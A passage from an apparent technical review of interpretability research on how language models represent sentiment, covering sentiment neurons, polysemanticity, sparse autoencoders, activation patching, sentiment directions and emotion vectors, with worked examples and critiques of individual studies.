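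The writing experiment concerns a different model again, the network itself. The classifier is a separate set of weights trained after the network, and the network doesn't use it to write. Holding the unit at −1 changes the network's predictions of the next byte, but deleting a column from the classifier's input doesn't. A unit can therefore steer the writing even if a separate classifier can do without it. Neither paper removes the unit from the network to test whether the network can still write a consistently negative review, so it is unknown whether the unit is necessary for that.

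In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured sufficiency and necessity inside a single network, Llama-3.1-8B, though not for sentiment. They looked for small groups of feed-forward neurons that the model repeatedly uses together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an".

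To test the group, they set all the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers to zero, except for four that matter on a large share of all prompts. They then kept different members of the group and measured the KL divergence between the original next-word probabilities and the new ones:

| Group members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| All except the strongest | 0.06 to 0.07 |
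| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron restores most of the original prediction by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who ran only the first test would call it the "an" neuron, and one who ran only the second would call it irrelevant.

The sentiment unit may also have substitutes, but not every influential neuron does. In a group of neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Finding out whether the sentiment unit has substitutes would require the same experiment, which no one has run on it.

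### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Calling something a "sentiment neuron" also implies that it responds only to sentiment. Researchers have found many neurons that seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces this evidence back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

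Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons using combinations of concepts, such as "A or B, but not C", rather than single labels. Many neurons in an image classifier matched a coherent concept, while others detected several unrelated ones. In models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, the neurons had learned shallow cues from individual words, which reflected biases in the training data. So a neuron may have one clear meaning because the network has learned a shortcut.

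Information can be easy to recover even when each neuron mixes several meanings. Let p be how strongly a text praises something and q how much it talks about food, and suppose that two neurons compute p + q and p − q. Both neurons are polysemantic, but their sum is 2p, which measures praise exactly. A researcher who examined one neuron at a time would find no sentiment neuron, even though the two neurons together represent sentiment exactly.

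Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. With three features and two neurons, no sum or difference of the neurons' activations can separate all three features in every text. The network can still tell them apart if only a few features are active at a time, because the pattern of activity then usually fits just one combination. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but the example with praise and food shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

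### When a neuron's meaning depends on the dataset

Researchers usually decide what a neuron represents by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what those sentences have in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this method can produce what they called an interpretability illusion. A neuron in BERT could appear to encode one simple concept when the sentences came from one dataset and a different concept when they came from another, although it actually encoded something more complex than either. They found the same illusion in directions that combine many neurons.

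A simplified case illustrates the cause. Suppose a neuron's value is a + b, where a measures praise and b measures talk of winning. Film reviews seldom mention winning, so b stays near zero and the sentences with the highest values are all enthusiastic. Match reports contain little praise, so their top sentences are all about victories. A researcher with the reviews will call it a praise neuron, and one with the match reports will call it a victory neuron. Each label fits its dataset but is incomplete, because the neuron responds to both praise and talk of winning. Bolukbasi and colleagues blamed both the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and the narrow range of sentences in common text collections.

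Their finding applies to the sentiment unit as well. Radford and colleagues plotted its values on film reviews, and Donnelly and Roegiest tested it on film and product reviews. Those results don't show what the unit does on news reports or recipes. If it did something else there, it would still classify reviews well, but "sentiment" would describe only its behaviour on reviews.

Testing a neuron on more varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, and argues that they are less prone to the illusion because their effect should be the same in any context. The paper also draws each neuron's top examples from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. It acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one type of text, and it leaves lower activations for later work. That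 is a serious gap for a sentiment neuron, because most sentences are not strongly positive or negative.

### Neurons or learned features

If single neurons mix meanings, a researcher can look for better units. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

f = g(W₁x), x̂ = W₂f

where x is the activation vector, g is a simple function that turns many entries of f into zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. The vector f is longer than x, and training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero. Each entry of f is a learned feature, and the corresponding column of W₂ is its direction in activation space. In the example with p and q, the hope is that one feature would respond only to praise and another only to food.

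Enthusiasm for these features rose from 2023 and then fell. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Methods based on features also generally failed to beat simpler ones at practical tasks. Researchers are still trying to improve these methods. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that their training method recovers every single-meaning feature if the data follow a statistical model they propose. The proof doesn't show that a real language model's activations follow that statistical model, but the practical version of the method outperformed others on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

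Evidence for using neurons as units of analysis has meanwhile improved. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features did no better at the same size.

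Their result depends on which numbers count as neurons. They used the values inside the feed-forward network, just after it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Using the network's output instead, where the coordinates have no such special role, took about 100 times as many neurons. Radford and colleagues suggested that single units in their LSTM might be more likely to develop their own meanings because its gates also act on each coordinate separately.

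Arora and colleagues also argue that neurons are a safer choice because they belong to the model. An SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out may matter to the prediction. In another experiment, they scaled one neuron up or down while the model answered questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

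The boldest claim for neurons came in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The 90% figure would be lower for whole neurons, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

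Cammarata bases part of his case on reinterpreting old examples. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but he says it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Such checks are valuable because it is easy to invent a label that fits known responses, and predicting responses to new pictures tests whether the label holds.

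Cammarata's estimates for language models are harder to assess. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison, because the figures come from different models and the tools also changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines "one meaning" too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

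Other recent work assumes the opposite. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes each feature by several concepts instead of one. The two sides differ partly over how broad a concept may be. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", which has one meaning if the label describes the idea and two if it describes the letters. When explaining a prediction, it is more useful to ask whether the label lets us correctly predict what happens when the neuron changes.

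By that standard, neurons have so far explained a limited part of what language models do. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, searched ten million prompts for groups of up to 128 neurons. On 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group that was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They note that the true share could be higher because their method may have missed other groups.

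None of this evidence settles whether a single neuron carries sentiment. Arora and colleagues' main comparison concerns grammar. Shilov and colleagues sort their groups of neurons into eight classes, which include common phrases, formatting and grammar but not sentiment. Shilov and colleagues also examined neurons only at the last position of each prompt. The last position is a reasonable place to look for a rule about the word after "an", but the opinion in a review builds up over many positions, so their search would miss a group of neurons that collected it at earlier ones.

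## What do causal interventions show about how models process sentiment?

Since 2023, several groups have studied sentiment and emotion in language models by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. Their main tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

### Activation patching on two short reviews

Take the prompts "The film was good. Sentiment:" and "The film was bad. Sentiment:". They have the same number of tokens and differ in only one. The model gives every possible next word a logit, and the number to watch is the logit difference, the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

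1. In the clean run, the model processes the "good" prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. Suppose the logit difference is +3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the "bad" prompt. Suppose the logit difference is −1.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the "bad" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the vector at the full stop after layer 6, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now +2.

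The recovery score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

The researcher repeats the third run for every layer, position or component of interest.

Patching is more selective than setting an activation to zero. An activation carries many pieces of information at once, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and zeroing destroys all of them. The two film prompts share their language, subject and grammar, so a swap changes only what depends on the opinion. Patching therefore finds only the components that handle this difference. A component that detects that both prompts are film reviews would score 0%, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

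Some scores follow from the set-up. Suppose the researcher patches the whole vector at one position and gets these results, in which the middle row is invented:

| Depth | "good" / "bad" | Full stop | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After a middle layer | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| After the last layer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows would be the same for any left-to-right language model. Before the first layer, the prompts differ in a single word vector, so replacing it turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the model computes the next word from the last position alone. We would learn about this particular model only from the middle row, which would show that much of the information about the opinion has moved to the full stop.

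The score also depends on the output measure. If the model has to choose between the two labels, logit differences of +3, −1 and +2 give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88. The same patch recovers about 90% of the effect when measured in probability, and all of it when only the predicted label counts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but they warn that a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. A patch that erased the model's preference between the labels would move the logit difference from −1 to 0 and score 25% without restoring any positive sentiment.

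### A direction for sentiment

In the best-known study of this kind, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They started with the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", filled with either two favourable or two unfavourable words. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector at the unfavourable adjectives from the average at the favourable ones. All five gave similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. These directions were spread over many coordinates, unlike the single sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues.

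To test the direction, they replaced only the part of an activation that lies along it. If h is the vector in the current run, h′ the vector from the other run and d the direction with length 1, then

h_new = h + ((h′ − h) · d) d

For example, let d be (0.6, 0.8), let h from a negative review be (1, −2), and let h′ from a positive review be (3, 1). Their values along d are −1.0 and 2.6, so the patch adds 3.6 times d to h, and the result is (3.16, 0.88). Both coordinates change, but h's component at right angles to d stays the same.

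The table shows results for Pythia-1.4b, using the best layer for each method. The directions come from the template, and the SST results show how well they carry over to phrases from real reviews:

| How the direction was found | Template: change in logit difference | Template: answers flipped | SST: change in logit difference | SST: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
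| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search, in the first row, trains the direction to affect the answer as much as possible when patched. This makes it the strongest method, but Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push activations into unusual states. The other methods in the table flip most answers on the template but only about one in six on SST. The direction clearly affects the answer in real reviews, but patching it in one layer usually isn't enough to change the label.

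Removing the sentiment direction at every token in every layer has a larger effect. In Pythia-2.8b, this reduced the logit difference by 71% and accuracy from 100% to 62% on SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model had labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

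Tigges and colleagues suspect that the sentiment direction could be split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that sentiment has more than one dimension. After the shared sentiment direction was removed, the activations still carried information about how a sentiment word was being used. Erasing the parts that held this information damaged it more than random or shuffled erasures did, and left more than 95% of the activity along the shared direction in place.

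### Sentiment at the commas

Tigges and colleagues found that the model's classification of a review depends partly on sentiment information carried at commas, even though commas have no sentiment of their own. When they removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy on the same SST reviews fell by 18 points, nearly half of the 38 points lost when they removed it everywhere. The logit difference fell by 18%, about a quarter of the 71% drop from removing the direction everywhere. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction. This suggests that most of what the commas contributed to the answer lay along that direction.

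They studied this more closely using short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. For this experiment, they held the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere. They then replaced the vectors that attention adds up with those from a story with the opposite preferences:

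| What they replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase and its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma only | −37% |

In a version with full stops, the punctuation became more important as more irrelevant text followed the preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there were no irrelevant tokens, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22.

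Mohankumar and colleagues guessed that a full stop in an LSTM draws attention because its hidden state summarises the sentence. The short vectors at punctuation marks in BERT were evidence against this explanation, but the patching results in Pythia support it. An attention map of the party stories would shade the comma after "John hates parties". Patching shows that the comma carries John's preference, so the shading is not noise. Patching also measures how much the comma contributes to the answer.

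### Which layers matter in GPT-2?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, December 2025) used patching to test a common view of how transformers process sentiment, which is that early layers detect emotional words and middle layers adjust them for context. The model was the smallest GPT-2, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11.

The single-word experiments supported the first half of this account. When sentences differed in one emotional word, patching at that word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, peaking at layer 0. The effect was also more consistent across sentences in these layers, where its variability averaged 0.038, compared with 0.356 in later layers. In 2,000 sentence pairs, patching at emotional words had a larger effect than patching at other words.

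For context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs covering phenomena such as negation ("nice" and "not nice"), sarcasm and changes of genre ("haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy). Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua rejects three hypotheses:

- Contextual effects peak in the middle layers. No phenomenon had its peak in layers 4 to 7.
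- Different phenomena use different layers. Most of them reportedly shared the same three top layers, 9, 10 and 11.
- The effects are spread across the layers. The later layers had more effect than the earlier ones.

The late layers had the largest share, but not a majority. The middle layers also had more than the 33% that an equal split would give each group of four layers.

The way Hatua measured sentiment may favour late layers. The output was the classification made by a linear probe, trained on the final layer's activations with 95% accuracy, rather than a word that GPT-2 predicted. Patching layer 11 changes the vectors that the probe uses directly, whereas a change in layer 2 must first pass through nine more layers. A patched late layer also contains the results of all the earlier ones. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching a late component can restore an answer even if an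 earlier component did the important computation. Similarly, the strong effect of emotional words in layer 0 is close to guaranteed, because at that depth the activations for the two sentences hardly differ at any other word. Zhang and Nanda add that the first feed-forward network in GPT-2 has a large effect on the output whatever the task.

The pairs meant to test context include plain word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". The effect of these swaps peaked in layer 11, while the effect of similar swaps in the first experiment peaked in layer 0. Because the text changes are so similar, the difference probably comes from how the two experiments patched the model and measured the effect, rather than from the model processing words and context in separate stages.

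Hatua also describes 14 phenomena but reports results for 15, apparently because one of them, the contrast between conditional and actual statements, is listed under both late and early peaks. Seven phenomena reportedly peak in layers 0 to 2, yet 13 of the 15 have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. These results can't both be true if the peak is the layer with the largest effect. Hatua also defines the hypothesis about distributed effects in two opposite ways, so the finding that effects concentrate in late layers refutes one version and supports the other. The study is reasonable evidence that late layers affect what a final-layer probe reads, but weak evidence for a two-stage process.

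### Two to four neurons per layer

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model produces emotional text. They told Llama-3.2-3B to reply to descriptions of everyday events in one of six emotions, such as anger or happiness, and computed a direction for each emotion in each layer. They then scored each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output points along that emotion's direction.

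Zeroing the two to four highest-scoring neurons in each of the model's 28 layers (56 to 112 neurons in total) sharply reduced an emotion score. Zeroing up to 128 per layer reduced the score only slightly more, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

The emotion score, however, was the sum, over all layers, of how far the vector at the last token pointed along the emotion direction. It was not a sentiment label or a judgement of the model's reply. Each neuron's ranking score is exactly the amount it adds to the emotion score in its own layer, so removing the top neurons is bound to lower the score there. Random neurons are a weak control because they weren't selected for a large contribution. The plateau is more informative because it suggests that a few neurons in each layer contribute much more than the rest. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would stop writing angry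 replies without them.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues combined selected neurons and attention heads into a circuit for each emotion, then added activity typical of that emotion to the circuit without instructing the model to express it. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of the replies as having the intended tone, compared with 98.96% when the replies were generated with an instruction to use the emotion. This shows that adding activity to the circuits can produce emotional text, but not that the model needs them to follow an ordinary instruction or classify a review.

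Adding the directions to Llama's activations produced the intended emotion in 91% of replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, it worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the other four emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions, but they did not test this.

### Emotion vectors and matched controls

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied sentiment classification more directly. They computed directions for eight emotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant, in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They then removed the part of each token's vector that lay in the space spanned by these directions. They took the label to which the model assigned the higher probability, "positive" or "negative", as its answer and measured the accuracy of these answers.

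On TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more. In the larger model, it changed 8.10% of their energy (squared length), compared with 0.35% for a random space. Almost any change that large might do more harm than such a small one.

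Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with changes of equal size. For each text, they removed only as much of the emotional part as it took to match the energy of a random removal, and compared the results over 50 random spaces:

| Model and data | No removal | Random space | Emotion space, matched | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 87.17% | 86.39% | 84.00% | 2.39 points |
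| 3B, TweetEval | 87.50% | 87.04% | 85.94% | 1.10 points |
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 90.00% | 89.81% | 89.15% | 0.66 points |
| 3B, SST-2 | 81.67% | 81.70% | 81.14% | 0.57 points |

The effects are much smaller than the 9 points suggested. Each test set had 600 texts, so the largest extra loss is about 14 texts and the smallest is three or four. Both TweetEval effects remained statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but neither SST-2 effect did. Only the smaller model's TweetEval effect remained significant under a second, stricter method.

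Matching also limits what the test can show. Energy grows with the square of the change, so in the larger model the matched test removed, on average, only about a fifth of the emotional part (√(0.35/8.10) ≈ 0.21). The test shows that a small push along emotional directions does more harm on TweetEval than an equally small random push, but not how much of the 9.7 points was due to the emotional content of what was removed.

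Even if the effect is real, it may not be specific to emotion. The emotion space contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, so removing the space also removes much of the ordinary sentiment. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established a "uniquely emotional mechanism". They also note that random spaces are only one possible control, and that removing other directions along which real texts vary might do as much harm.

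The same problem affects the earlier results for the sentiment direction. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a random direction holds almost none of an activation, so it's unsurprising that Tigges and colleagues found no effect when they removed a few. This objection applies less to their patching results because the replacement values come from real texts, but a comparison with changes of equal size would be stronger.

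### When a backup takes over

An intervention can also miss a cause if another one is enough by itself, as in Mueller's example of the two rocks. With patching, this depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both respond to "good" and feed a third neuron that produces the label "positive":

| What the third neuron needs | A from "bad" into the "good" run | A from "good" into the "bad" run |
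|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | no effect | restores "positive" |
| Both A and B | breaks "positive" | no effect |

The first kind of patch tests whether A is necessary in that run, and the second tests whether A is sufficient to restore the answer. Mueller recommends using both, along with tests on combinations of components. He acknowledges that no one has yet shown that large language models contain components that are fully redundant while both are active.

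Researchers have, however, found backups that take over only when the main component fails. In a task about names, removing an attention head that copies the right name caused another head to start copying it. The backup usually makes up only part of the loss, about 70% in one study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. This drop is still visible in the logits but may not change any labels.

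Removing one component at a time would also miss the backup, because the backup does little until the main head is gone. Tigges and colleagues mention this kind of self-repair as one reason their interventions may not account for all of the model's performance. The accuracy that remained after they removed the sentiment direction could come from backups, from sentiment information outside that direction, or both.

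### Activations that no text produces

Every intervention creates a state that the model might never reach by itself. In the patched run on the film prompts, the vector at the full stop reflects "good" while the word before it is "bad". Each vector comes from a real run, but no ordinary text produces this combination. Holding the attention weights fixed, as in the comma experiment, is similarly artificial.

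Patching results are less trustworthy when the corruption is more drastic. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of creating the corrupted run: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's vector. On factual questions, the noise made the effects of some layers look two to five times larger. In the task about names, it made an attention head that normally helps appear to hurt performance. They suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal computation, so a patching result may partly reflect how the model behaves when disrupted.

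Steering carries the same risk. Researchers add a direction, often multiplied by a large factor, to the model's activations and then check the text it writes. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored the coherence of steered text on a scale up to 10. Text steered towards joy averaged 8.45, but text steered towards anger averaged 2.43 and was full of profanity. The paper suggests that steering towards anger may push hidden states into regions the model has never encountered. The output became more negative, but this is weak evidence of how the model handles an ordinary complaint.

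### From a location to an algorithm

Patching can locate a layer that affects sentiment, but it doesn't show whether that layer computes the sentiment, stores it or passes it on. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) makes this distinction and adds a steering test at the layers its patching identified. Subtracting a "good news" direction there shifted 70% to 84% of 50 neutral prompts towards negative sentiment, depending on the model. This is evidence that the layers can represent sentiment as a direction, but it doesn't show how the models compute a sentence's sentiment.

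If patching one layer doesn't change a model's output, that layer may still contain the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched parts of an image model that counts objects. Patching the position of an additional object changed the count only in early layers, presumably because the relevant information had already been collected from that position before the later layers.

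Tigges and colleagues came closest to describing an algorithm, but only for the template reviews. In GPT-2 small, they traced the answer to nine attention heads. Some copy information from the adjective and verb to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt, and others collect information from all three words to predict the next word. When they patched this circuit at the adjective and verb, 97% of the answers flipped. Patching only the sentiment direction there flipped 58%, so the circuit also carries relevant information outside that direction.

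The account leaves out negation. In 27 short examples such as "Don't doubt it", the vector at the negated word usually moved from the negative to the positive side of the sentiment direction between the first and tenth layers. This shows where the change happens but not which components cause it. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward networks do, but they hardly studied them. Hatua's finding that negation has a large effect in layer 11 doesn't explain how "not" changes the contribution of "good" either.

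For a single review, an attention map gives each token a non-negative weight and a neuron list gives a ranking, but neither measures how much the prediction would change if an activation were different. A recovery score does, and it is negative when a patch moves the output further from the clean answer. Unlike a map, it requires a second text for comparison. To study "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", a researcher could replace "n't" with a neutral word or replace the favourable words with unfavourable ones. The first comparison would find components that handle the negation, and the second would find those that handle "cleverness" and "wit". Both could be correct explanations of the same label, but each would leave out whatever its two texts have in common.
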